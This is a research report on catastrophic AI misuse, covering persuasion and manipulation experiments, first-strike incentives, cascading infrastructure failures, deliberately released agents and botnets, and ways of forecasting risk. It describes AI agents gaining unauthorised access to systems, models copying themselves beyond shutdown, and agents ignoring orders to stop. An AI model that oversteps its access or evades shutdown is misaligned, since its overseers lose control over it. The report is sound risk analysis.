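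### What makes persuasion harmful

Persuasion gives people reasons they can examine, while manipulation bypasses their judgement, for example through invented evidence, a hidden identity or a friendship that exists only to promote someone's cause. Harmful manipulation, as a form of misuse, is the deliberate use of such methods to make people believe or do things that damage them or others.

Fraud uses the same methods to take money or property from particular victims. Ordinary propaganda may be full of lies, but it sends the same one-sided message to a mass audience, so opponents can read it and respond. They can't easily respond to millions of different private conversations with a chatbot.

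Persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) summarises the relevant capability in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as influencing people "through sophisticated argumentation or deception", which covers good arguments as well as lies. The code lists harmful manipulation among its systemic risks, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), whereas OpenAI has dropped persuasion from the categories it tracks. Most experiments measure persuasion of any kind, so they show how much AI can influence people but not whether it does so fairly.

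The catastrophic claim is that AI persuasion could become so strong, cheap and centrally controlled that a population could no longer correct its rulers or agree on basic facts. For this to happen, five things would have to be true:

1. AI persuades people better than skilled humans do.
2. The effect lasts, or the persuader can keep renewing it.
3. It works on very large numbers of people in ordinary life.
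4. Opponents can't counter it.
5. The damage is severe and hard to reverse.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with five groups of human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 participants. In most of the experiments, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

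The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

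| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. No individual debater or online worker had an estimated effect above the AI average.

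The AI systems' lead over the coached debaters came from the speed and length of their replies. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, the lead disappeared. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and restricted AI about 12, and across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more. These results are a reason to doubt that the lead would carry over to speech, where AI can't deliver words much faster than a person can. The experiments did not test speech, or persuaders whom the audience already knew and trusted.

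Tailoring messages to each person's data seems to make AI only slightly more persuasive, though fears about AI persuasion often centre on it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that using personal information added less than half a point on average. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Hackenburg's team found conversation with AI 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, but Argyle's team found it not clearly better.

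People also act on what AI tells them. In the contest with canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence, although their firm had collected money for the charity for years. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI, which averaged seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

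The AI versions that changed the most opinions differed from those that produced the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Someone who wants to bring a crowd into the street may therefore be able to do it by mobilizing existing supporters, without changing anyone's mind.

### How quickly the effect fades

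In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues collected new ratings from 2,782 of their participants. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

More of the persuasive effect remains over shorter periods. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of it was left after a month. So AI persuasion outlasts the conversation, but most of the effect is gone within a year.

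A persuader could try to make up for this by coming back. If each conversation adds *e* points, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect is left when the next one starts, the total just after a conversation approaches

e / (1 − r)

Suppose someone talks to a persuasive chatbot once a month, each conversation shifts their opinion by 13 points, and 40% of the total shift remains a month later. The shift would level off at about 22 points after each conversation and about 9 points just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful, because people who already mostly agree have less room to move. Even on that generous assumption, the effect would fade if the conversations stopped, so lasting control of opinion would require continued access to people.

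### Getting people to listen

Paid participants in a study read what the chatbot writes, but a real campaign first has to get people's attention, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In surveys of 10,417 people, their chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. Even when they offered $1 for a conversation, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

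The researchers estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for YouTube advertisements, but their assumptions favour the chatbot. They assume that advertisements keep only 1% of their survey effect in real life, the lowest of 12 experts' estimates, and that chatbots keep all of theirs, which they acknowledge may be too generous. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

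At these response rates, the effect on a society would be much smaller than the effect in a study. If one person in a hundred has the conversation and moves 13 points, average opinion moves by 0.13 points, of which about 0.02 points would remain some months later. If everyone had the conversation, average opinion would move by 13 points at first, and about 2 points would remain. Even then, the shift would be in agreement with only one policy. For a population to become unable to correct its rulers, such shifts would have to happen on many issues at once, change how people vote or protest, and last through the next election.

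But these costs apply to an outsider who has to buy attention. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics. A company that slanted its assistant, or a government that forced it to, would have an audience at almost no extra cost. Users might also trust a familiar assistant more than a stranger in a chat window. The owner of a popular assistant is therefore a much more serious potential source of mass manipulation than a political campaign or a foreign troll farm. However, a slant strong enough to matter would be hard to hide from users who compared the assistant with a rival's.

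### Elections and influence operations

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Sceptics take this as the best guide to how much AI will sway voters, since campaigns have spent heavily for decades and persuaded few people.

Vargiu and Nai describe an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. The conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. The same researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In a Massachusetts experiment about a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than ten points.

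Judging by those results, people seem to change their minds easily about a question they have hardly thought about, but much less easily about a famous politician. This difference matters for the catastrophic claim because loyalty to a government or a constitution is probably closer to the second kind of opinion. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain. An AI that hid its intent might be more persuasive, but people outside an experiment can also end the conversation.

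There is less evidence from actual operations. SEE Check, a fact-checking outlet, describes state-backed campaigns, including Russian ones, that use generative AI to write propaganda faster, translate it and flood websites with it. It adds that such campaigns could also target the training data of AI assistants, which may repeat a claim as fact if it appears there often enough. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

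These accounts measure what the operators produced, not how many people changed their minds, and none identifies an election that AI persuasion decided. Public concern goes far beyond this evidence. In a survey of eight countries cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, 84% of people were worried about the use of AI to create fake content.

### Distrust and rival persuaders

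*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint on AI and online information, predicts that most people will continue to follow little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. AI makes messages easier to produce without increasing the time people have to read them.

Distrust could also limit AI persuasion, but giving people a reason to doubt a chatbot's motives seems to work better than simply labelling it as an AI. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or claimed to be human. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT became less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Defenders could use this effect by exposing a slanted chatbot, but a manipulator could also use it by accusing an honest one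 of bias.

Opponents can also use persuasive AI. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine by having a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. That made it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model from August 2024. If this remains possible, nobody will have a monopoly on persuasive AI for long, which weakens the catastrophic claim.

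It is easier to monopolise the AI systems people use than the ability to build persuasive ones. An opposition party with an excellent chatbot still needs people to use it. The companies behind the most popular systems can decide which positions those systems will argue for, which would give the companies influence even if every customer had equal access. A government that controls the country's AI companies can also exclude rivals. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* lists such government control among the cases where AI's political effects are likely to be greatest, since a state could build its preferred account of events into the technology itself. The usual sceptical arguments about competing messages are weak in this case because the state has removed the competition.

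### Whether a society could lose its shared facts

Citizens can disagree fiercely about policy and still agree on who won an election or how many people died in a flood. They could lose these shared facts if a single persuader gave everyone the same false account, or if many persuaders each gave their own audience a different one.

When there are many persuaders, the problem is partly the number of claims they make. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive combinations of model and method made about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

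Participants in the 2026 experiments rarely noticed when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether people thought the persuader had lied, and false claims left people feeling just as well informed as true ones. Hearing both sides would give a listener twice as many claims but no better way to check them. However, some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so a public that got its political information from AI could end up better informed than it is now.

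*AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), from Columbia SIPA's Institute of Global Politics, reports that AI-made text, images and video are now common on most social media sites, and that much of it is designed only to attract attention. The institute proposes a research programme on how much this matters. Sceptics can fairly argue that the internet already held far more false stories than anyone could read, and that a larger supply does not increase demand for them.

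Beliefs about other people may be easier to manipulate than beliefs about the world. Citizens who want to remove a government need to expect others to join them, as officers do in a coup. A persuader could leave each person's opinion of the government alone and convince them that everyone else was content. The experiments did not test this, but it would take less persuasion than turning opponents into supporters, and private conversations suit it because nobody can see what others are being told.

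The follow-up results suggest that a society could recover once the persuasion stopped, because most of the effect fades within months. Even after a lifetime of propaganda, Soviet officials lost faith in their system when they saw how people lived abroad. To make the damage permanent, the persuader would have to control the country's channels and shut out foreign ones indefinitely, which would take the police, officials or machines of a tyranny. Manipulation could help such a regime last, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it could replace the regime.

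### Manipulation as a means to something worse

On present evidence, mass manipulation is more dangerous as a step towards another catastrophe than as a catastrophe in itself. Controlling a population permanently would require an effect that never wears off, but a coup may need one that lasts only a few days. The plotters have to bring committed supporters into the streets and keep everyone else at home, and the petition experiments suggest that AI is good at getting existing supporters to act. A government that wants its public to accept a war may also need only a temporary effect, because the fighting will already have started if opinion turns against the war within a year.

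Manipulation could also target a few hundred officers or officials instead of the public. Reaching so few people takes little effort, and their choices matter more than those of millions of voters. But they may be harder to persuade, because they have colleagues to consult and their own sources of information.

Manipulation could also wreck the response to a crisis unrelated to AI. Suppose an epidemic will die out if 80% of people accept a vaccine, and 83% intend to. A campaign that dissuaded 4% of the population would keep the epidemic going, although a shift that small would look unimportant in an opinion survey. If 95% intended to accept the vaccine, the epidemic would die out despite the same campaign. The harm therefore depends heavily on how close the response already was to failing. Health authorities with persuasive AI of their own might also win back some of the people the campaign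 dissuaded.

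## War, cascading collapse and autonomous agents released on purpose

A campaign that turns 4% of a country against a vaccine does most of its harm through the epidemic that follows. Other misuses of AI could also lead to much more harm than they do directly. A government could frighten a rival into war, a cyberattack on banks could end up stopping food deliveries, and an AI agent could keep attacking after the person who released it wanted it to stop.

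### Why a government might strike first

A great-power war is a war between the most powerful states, such as the United States and China. 80,000 Hours estimates a 1 in 3 chance of one before 2050. Using AI to prepare a surprise attack is misuse because the government doing so intends the harm. If a war starts because someone believes a faulty warning, it is an accident, although they may believe the warning only because a rival has been preparing a surprise attack.

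Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. A government that thinks only about its own losses would find it better to strike first when

A < p × B + (1 − p) × D

Here *A* is what it expects to lose by striking first, *B* is what it would lose if the rival struck first, and *p* is the chance that the rival will attack. *D* is what it expects to lose if no attack comes, which in ordinary times is close to zero. The table uses invented losses on a scale where 100 is total destruction.

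| Situation | A | B | D | Striking first looks better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides can retaliate | 90 | 95 | 0 | About 95% |
| AI helps a government find its rival's missiles | 60 | 95 | 0 | About 63% |
| The rival is also close to lasting dominance | 60 | 95 | 40 | About 36% |

If AI could locate hidden missiles, an attacker could destroy more of them and would face less retaliation. The side with the exposed missiles would then have a reason to launch first, because it might lose any missiles it didn't use. As each government grew more afraid of an attack, it would become more likely to attack, which would make the other more afraid too.

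The prospect of lasting dominance changes the calculation even if nobody plans to attack. Peace looks like a slow defeat to a government that believes AI will soon make its rival permanently unbeatable in war. If the expected loss from peace rose above 60 in this example, the government would have a reason to strike even if it were certain that its rival never would.

According to 80,000 Hours, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that an arms race could be destabilising even before anyone deployed the new technology, because a state only has to believe that its opponent has new nuclear capabilities. An exaggerated claim about being able to find submarines could therefore be almost as dangerous as the real ability.

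AI could also leave leaders with less time to think. In 1983, false alarms nearly caused a nuclear war. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm every ten years, and its leaders, when they have time to check, wrongly act on one in a thousand. The chance of an accidental war over fifty years is then about 0.5%. If leaders who had to decide faster wrongly acted on one in a hundred, the chance would be about 5%.

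But AI might also make false alarms rarer by detecting launches more reliably, and it might help states make agreements they can verify. 80,000 Hours is uncertain whether AI will substantially raise the risk of conflict in the short term. The effect may depend on which uses come first, since some advances in analysing sensor data could both rule out false alarms and expose hidden missiles.

The comparison of losses also leaves out less destructive responses than war. A government with exposed missiles can move them, build more or negotiate. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite false alarms and severe crises. So there is a good case that AI could weaken deterrence, but much less evidence that the effect would be large enough to cause a war.

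### Why war ranks so high

Martin ranked war first among his scenarios partly because it has a clear route to mass destruction. He thinks AI could speed up weapons development, produce weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, and automate military systems that miscalculate. He also thinks competition over advanced AI could make the future seem all-or-nothing, which is the fear of lasting dominance described above.

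In his scenario "60 Second War", the United States and China compete over Taiwan and over the development of AI that matches human abilities. Their arms race produces lethal bioweapons, swarms of AI-driven drones and new kinds of nuclear weapon. China then invades Taiwan, and the war does more damage than a nuclear war would.

Bioweapons are the only weapons in this story that Martin expects in the near term. He puts autonomous drones, automated command systems and faster weapons research in an intermediate group, and treats advanced nuclear arms as a long-term risk. A war in the next few years would therefore probably lack much of what makes his scenario so destructive. But technology can move quickly. 80,000 Hours gives the example of nuclear weapons, which scientists first theorised only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima.

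A better reason to rank war highly is that it makes other catastrophes more likely. War would weaken the safeguards against a coup, and a losing government might use a dangerous weapon that it would never use in peacetime. Martin rates severity only by whether a war would itself end in existential catastrophe, so the rating may understate the danger.

### What RAND found about extinction

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined how AI might contribute to human extinction and what could prevent it. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* reports their conclusion that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command and control systems through which leaders order a launch have strict safeguards.

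RAND said this finding could change if states built AI models into the chain of nuclear decisions, or if models gained unauthorised access to the systems involved. Governments can prevent the first by deciding not to do it. They have less control over the second, especially after a year in which AI agents broke into systems their developers never meant them to reach.

RAND's finding is reassuring about AI launching missiles, but it does not cover a president who orders a launch because he fears a rival's AI. The safeguards exist to stop unauthorised launches, so they would not stop one he had authorised. The arguments about striking first therefore still apply.

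RAND noted that recent progress in AI could transform the design of synthetic pathogens. In its biological weapons scenario, people create new pathogens in a laboratory, deliver them to several places and infect large populations. This is a case of misuse because people, rather than autonomous AI, would oversee and carry out the attack. Several steps would still depend on human skill and access to materials.

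### How one failure causes another

Power, payments, communications and food supply depend on each other. When the electricity fails, shops can't take card payments, refrigerated food spoils, petrol pumps stop and mobile networks last only as long as their backup power. Repair crews struggle to get fuel and instructions, so the power stays off for longer. An attacker who can disable only the grid may therefore disable the other systems too.

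The effects of a cyberattack can spread far beyond its target, as happened in 2016. Criminals had used malicious software called Mirai to build a botnet, a network of infected devices that someone controls remotely without their owners' knowledge. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese-language column from 凤凰网, reports that Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak.

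The criminals were targeting Sony's PlayStation Network. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* explains that the attack also hit Dyn, a company that helped computers find websites by name. Amazon, PayPal, Reddit, Twitter and GitHub went offline for many users in the United States and parts of Europe. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue. The total loss across all companies was certainly higher, but the attack destroyed nothing. It flooded computers with traffic, and the websites could work again once the traffic stopped.

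A small formula helps to explain why some failures stay small. Suppose that each failed system causes an average of *R* other systems to fail. If *R* is below 1, the average number of failures, including the original one, is

1 / (1 − R)

When *R* is 0.5 the total is two, at 0.9 it is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. If *R* is 1 or more, the failures can keep spreading until few connected systems are left. Hospital generators and shops that accept cash lower *R*, while reliance on the same supplier raises it. Because small changes in *R* near 1 have a large effect on the total, engineers could easily misjudge how safe a network is.

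In 2024, a faulty update from a single cybersecurity firm accidentally grounded flights and disrupted banks, hospitals, news outlets and government offices around the world. Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* cites the episode as evidence of how much depends on a few providers. Someone who deliberately corrupted such an update might have caused much more damage, and might also have tried to prevent a quick repair.

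AI could become another shared dependency if banks, hospitals and armies all build their services on a few models. In Martin's scenario "Cascading Collapse", hackers backed by a rogue state attack an enemy's financial system in retaliation for an earlier cyberattack. The attack spreads through AI services that share weaknesses, and most of the damage happens outside the target country. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and essential services. Recovery is slow because experts have to rebuild or replace the damaged systems.

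### From an outage to a global catastrophe

An outage kills many people when it outlasts their reserves and help can't reach them. If a city has a week's supply of food, a two-day power cut causes financial losses and some deaths. In a two-month power cut, the city would need food from other regions, which could provide it only if their own systems still worked. To cause a global catastrophe, an attack would have to affect many countries at once, prevent repairs for months and overwhelm people's efforts to cope.

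Physical damage would make this more likely, because replacing large machines usually takes longer than reinstalling software. Bad timing would too, because a country that could survive a long outage in normal times might not survive one during a war, an epidemic or a poor harvest.

Several analysts, including 80,000 Hours, doubt that a cyberattack alone could end humanity. Martin finds no obvious path from general decay to existential catastrophe, except through the spread of dangerous weapons. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many different places and circumstances, so some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who claims otherwise has to explain why repair, adaptation and survival would all fail, and evidence that a network is fragile does not explain this.

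These arguments are convincing about extinction, but a global catastrophe requires far fewer deaths. If a failure lasting several months affected a billion people and killed 1% of them, it would reach Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million deaths. Nobody has shown that an attacker could cause such a failure. The survival of isolated farming communities is also weak evidence about how many people would die in cities.

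Rai reports that the panel of 272 experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical precautions. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. The 12% could therefore consist mostly of attacks that cause large financial losses but kill few people. It also doesn't separate cyberattacks from weapons.

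The clearest way a cyberattack could lead to something worse is through deadlier weapons. It could give a group access to them. It might also help trigger a nuclear war, because a state could mistake a spreading failure for preparation for an attack, particularly if the failure affected its warning systems or military communications.

### When a user can't take an agent back

Someone could give an AI agent a destructive aim, such as attacking hospitals in a particular country, and let it run. This is misuse even if the agent chooses targets the person had never heard of, because the person intended that kind of harm.

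Misuse becomes loss of control when the agent acts against the intentions of the person who released it and can't reliably be stopped. For example, an extortionist might release an agent, demand a ransom and order the agent to stop once the victim pays. If the agent carries on, the crime has become loss of control, even though the agent is doing the same thing as before. The victim has paid for nothing, and arresting the extortionist won't end the attack.

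Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told Boston 25 News that if an AI agent got itself running on outside computers, there might be nobody who could turn it off. The computers' owners might not know it was there. He was describing an AI system that breaks rules to reach its own goal, but a person who released an agent on purpose could create the same problem and would have no reason to help solve it.

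Such a release would bypass many of the usual protections. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and testing, while the risk of losing control depends on careful training, inspection and a willingness to hold a model back. But safeguards do little once an attacker has a model running without them, and training a model to follow instructions faithfully doesn't help if the instructions are destructive.

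An attacker can try to avoid a company's safeguards by using a freely downloadable model. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw malicious users switch to such models after its safeguards got in their way. Agents built on these models would probably be weaker than those available inside the leading companies, at least for a while. How long that gap lasts matters more for this danger than almost anything a company does to monitor its customers.

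Few people have a motive to release an agent that they can't control. Most cybercriminals want money. In March 2026, for example, American, German and Canadian authorities targeted several botnets whose operators were renting them out, and a botnet they couldn't control would be worthless to them. The most likely perpetrators are people who want destruction for its own sake, a government that is losing a war, or a careless criminal who wrongly expects to stay in control. The careless criminal may be the most common of these, and laws against deliberate destruction would not deter someone who doesn't intend to cause it.

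### Amodei's forecast

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that within 6 to 12 months (about March to September 2027), a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. He thought it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the potential damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards. He did not predict that such an attack would happen.

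Amodei reasoned from the Hugging Face break-in rather than from a deliberate release. OpenAI's agents did little economic damage there, but he argued that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have been catastrophic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that his own company's models had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

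Damage of this size would be severe by OpenAI's definition and catastrophic by that of the 272-expert study, but far below Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of $10 trillion. For example, $500 billion is 5% of that threshold.

Many security specialists rejected the forecast, mostly because of the word "entire". In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the internet has no central switch or single operating system to attack. Its millions of routers come from different manufacturers, and its designers built it to survive the loss of any part. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify called a complete takeover nearly impossible and very expensive, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

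The scale of earlier botnets supports them. Four large botnets that authorities targeted in March 2026 had infected more than 3 million devices in total, according to 凤凰网. That is well under 1% of the billions of devices connected to the internet.

Diversity is less of an obstacle to someone who only wants to cause enormous damage. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global effect by compromising a few widely used software providers, and that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage. The faulty update of 2024 makes this believable. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, likewise thinks an attack could be a disaster without affecting the whole internet.

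Computing power is a harder problem for Amodei's swarm. An ordinary botnet costs little to run, but AI agents need powerful chips, which are scarce. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, pointed out that companies can cut off agents that use commercial models, and that someone still has to pay for computing when agents use free ones. He called this a leash that defenders had never had on a botnet. A government would be much less restrained by it than a criminal gang, because a government may have its own data centres.

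Other critics think Amodei misread the Hugging Face break-in. The agents were taking a hacking test with their safety filters switched off, and Misra said the test environment's security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, blamed negligence rather than an extraordinarily capable AI. These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary products will suddenly behave this way, but they are much less reassuring about deliberate release, because an attacker would also switch off the filters and would not bother with a secure test environment.

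In October, Anthropic answered some of the objections with experiments on whether small AI models could copy themselves between devices. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that small models could do many of the tasks involved but could not reliably complete the whole process. Some stronger models completed it, but only on a simplified test network with some security measures removed. Anthropic projected that small models could reach this ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

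Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in the announcement, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, was more worried and told Engadget he would have expected the danger around the summer of 2027. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the likelihood unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

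The tests also suggested that such an AI would spread slowly, since parts of the process could take days on cheap devices. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, a single infection would take about seven weeks to reach the 65,000 that Mirai infected in one day. Defenders would have far more time to notice and respond, but the software could adapt to their response and would have no central computer to shut down.

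A takeover of the entire internet by September 2027 therefore looks unlikely, while a smaller attack that costs tens of billions of dollars is more plausible. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a well-known study of Mirai, expects AI to change who does the work of building botnets rather than what botnets can do. Each new type of device used to require extra work from a skilled person. If AI does that work, more people could become able to release something destructive well before any agent can take over the internet.

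## How analysts look for unlisted scenarios and judge their likelihood

Security specialists could compare Amodei's forecast with the history of botnets, but an AI-enabled coup and most other extreme misuses of AI have no precedent to compare a forecast with.

AI misuse so far has been on a smaller scale. In interviews, 27 former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram described using AI to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and try new tactics. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that the group has used AI since 2023, but that such cases have not yet reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack. An analyst who counted only catastrophes would therefore find none. This is weak evidence of safety, because even if the chance of a catastrophe were 20% every year, three years would pass without one about half the time.

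Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, contrast this with drug safety. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and can count how often it happens. With advanced AI, analysts may not know which harms to look for. A list built from past incidents also encourages what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record. Thomas Schelling, a theorist of nuclear strategy, saw a similar mistake behind the surprise at Pearl Harbor, writing in 1962 that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable (cited in Lidovky.cz, *Čtvrtstoletí od 11. září znásobuje teroristickou hrozbu umělá inteligence*).

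Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Thinking of a new scenario and judging its likelihood are separate tasks, and a method that does one well may not help with the other.

### Asking 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts that Rai describes. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

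The experts rated 24 categories of risk from an earlier project, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Each expert rated only the categories they knew about, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters. They divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, with each point representing a 1% chance of that level by 2030. Besides the million deaths or $100 billion in losses, the catastrophic level included damage such as "authoritarian lock-in".

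They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they are, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the five categories with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
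| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The severity scores are so close that their order means little. The chances of catastrophe are averages that hide sharp disagreement. An average of 18% could mean that everyone said 18%, or that a fifth of the panel said 70% and the rest 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that opinions differed most about these extreme outcomes. When they asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, no more than 27% chose any one category.

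Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 categories had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These percentages can't simply be added up, because the overall chance depends on how the risks are related. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely, but if a single event would cause all of them, the chance would still be 10%. The study did not include a question about how the risks are related.

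The estimates may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but those are for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people rather than one million.

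The panel could rate only the categories it was given, which is a bigger weakness when looking for unlisted dangers. A scenario missing from all 74 frameworks had little chance of getting its own category. Even a known scenario can go without a separate rating if it falls within a broad category. AI-enabled coups, for example, fall under centralised power, so the 18% is not an estimate for coups.

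### Writing disasters for insurers to price

The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One exercise described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Insurers had to estimate the property damage, the lost business and the medical costs of workers in the path of the dust.

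Carpenter and colleagues want to do this routinely for AI. In their procedure, an agency first writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who acts, in what order, and what could have prevented it. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for a living, then estimates how likely the event is and what it would cost. The underwriters also update their estimates for disasters that really happen. The agency combines all of these into one estimate of the risk, publishes it with the account, and starts on another account. In one example account, a terrorist makes a nerve agent with an AI system's help and releases it on the New York subway.

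The expected yearly loss from a scenario is

λ × ξ

where *λ* is how often the event happens per year and *ξ* is the average loss when it does. Analysts who do not write scenarios might think of this one anyway, with probability *π*. On average, their estimate falls short of the underwriters' by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

For example, an event that happens once in 500 years and costs $200 billion has an expected cost of $400 million a year. If analysts had a 25% chance of thinking of it, their estimates would leave out $300 million a year on average.

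This is only the gap between two estimates, and the underwriters could be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, but there is no real event to check them against. If underwriters tend to exaggerate, more stories will produce more exaggeration. Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters should help, because then nobody judges the likelihood of a scenario they invented. Detail can also reduce exaggerated fears, since a sequence of steps is easier to assess than a vague prediction of disaster, and some of the steps may turn out to be implausible.

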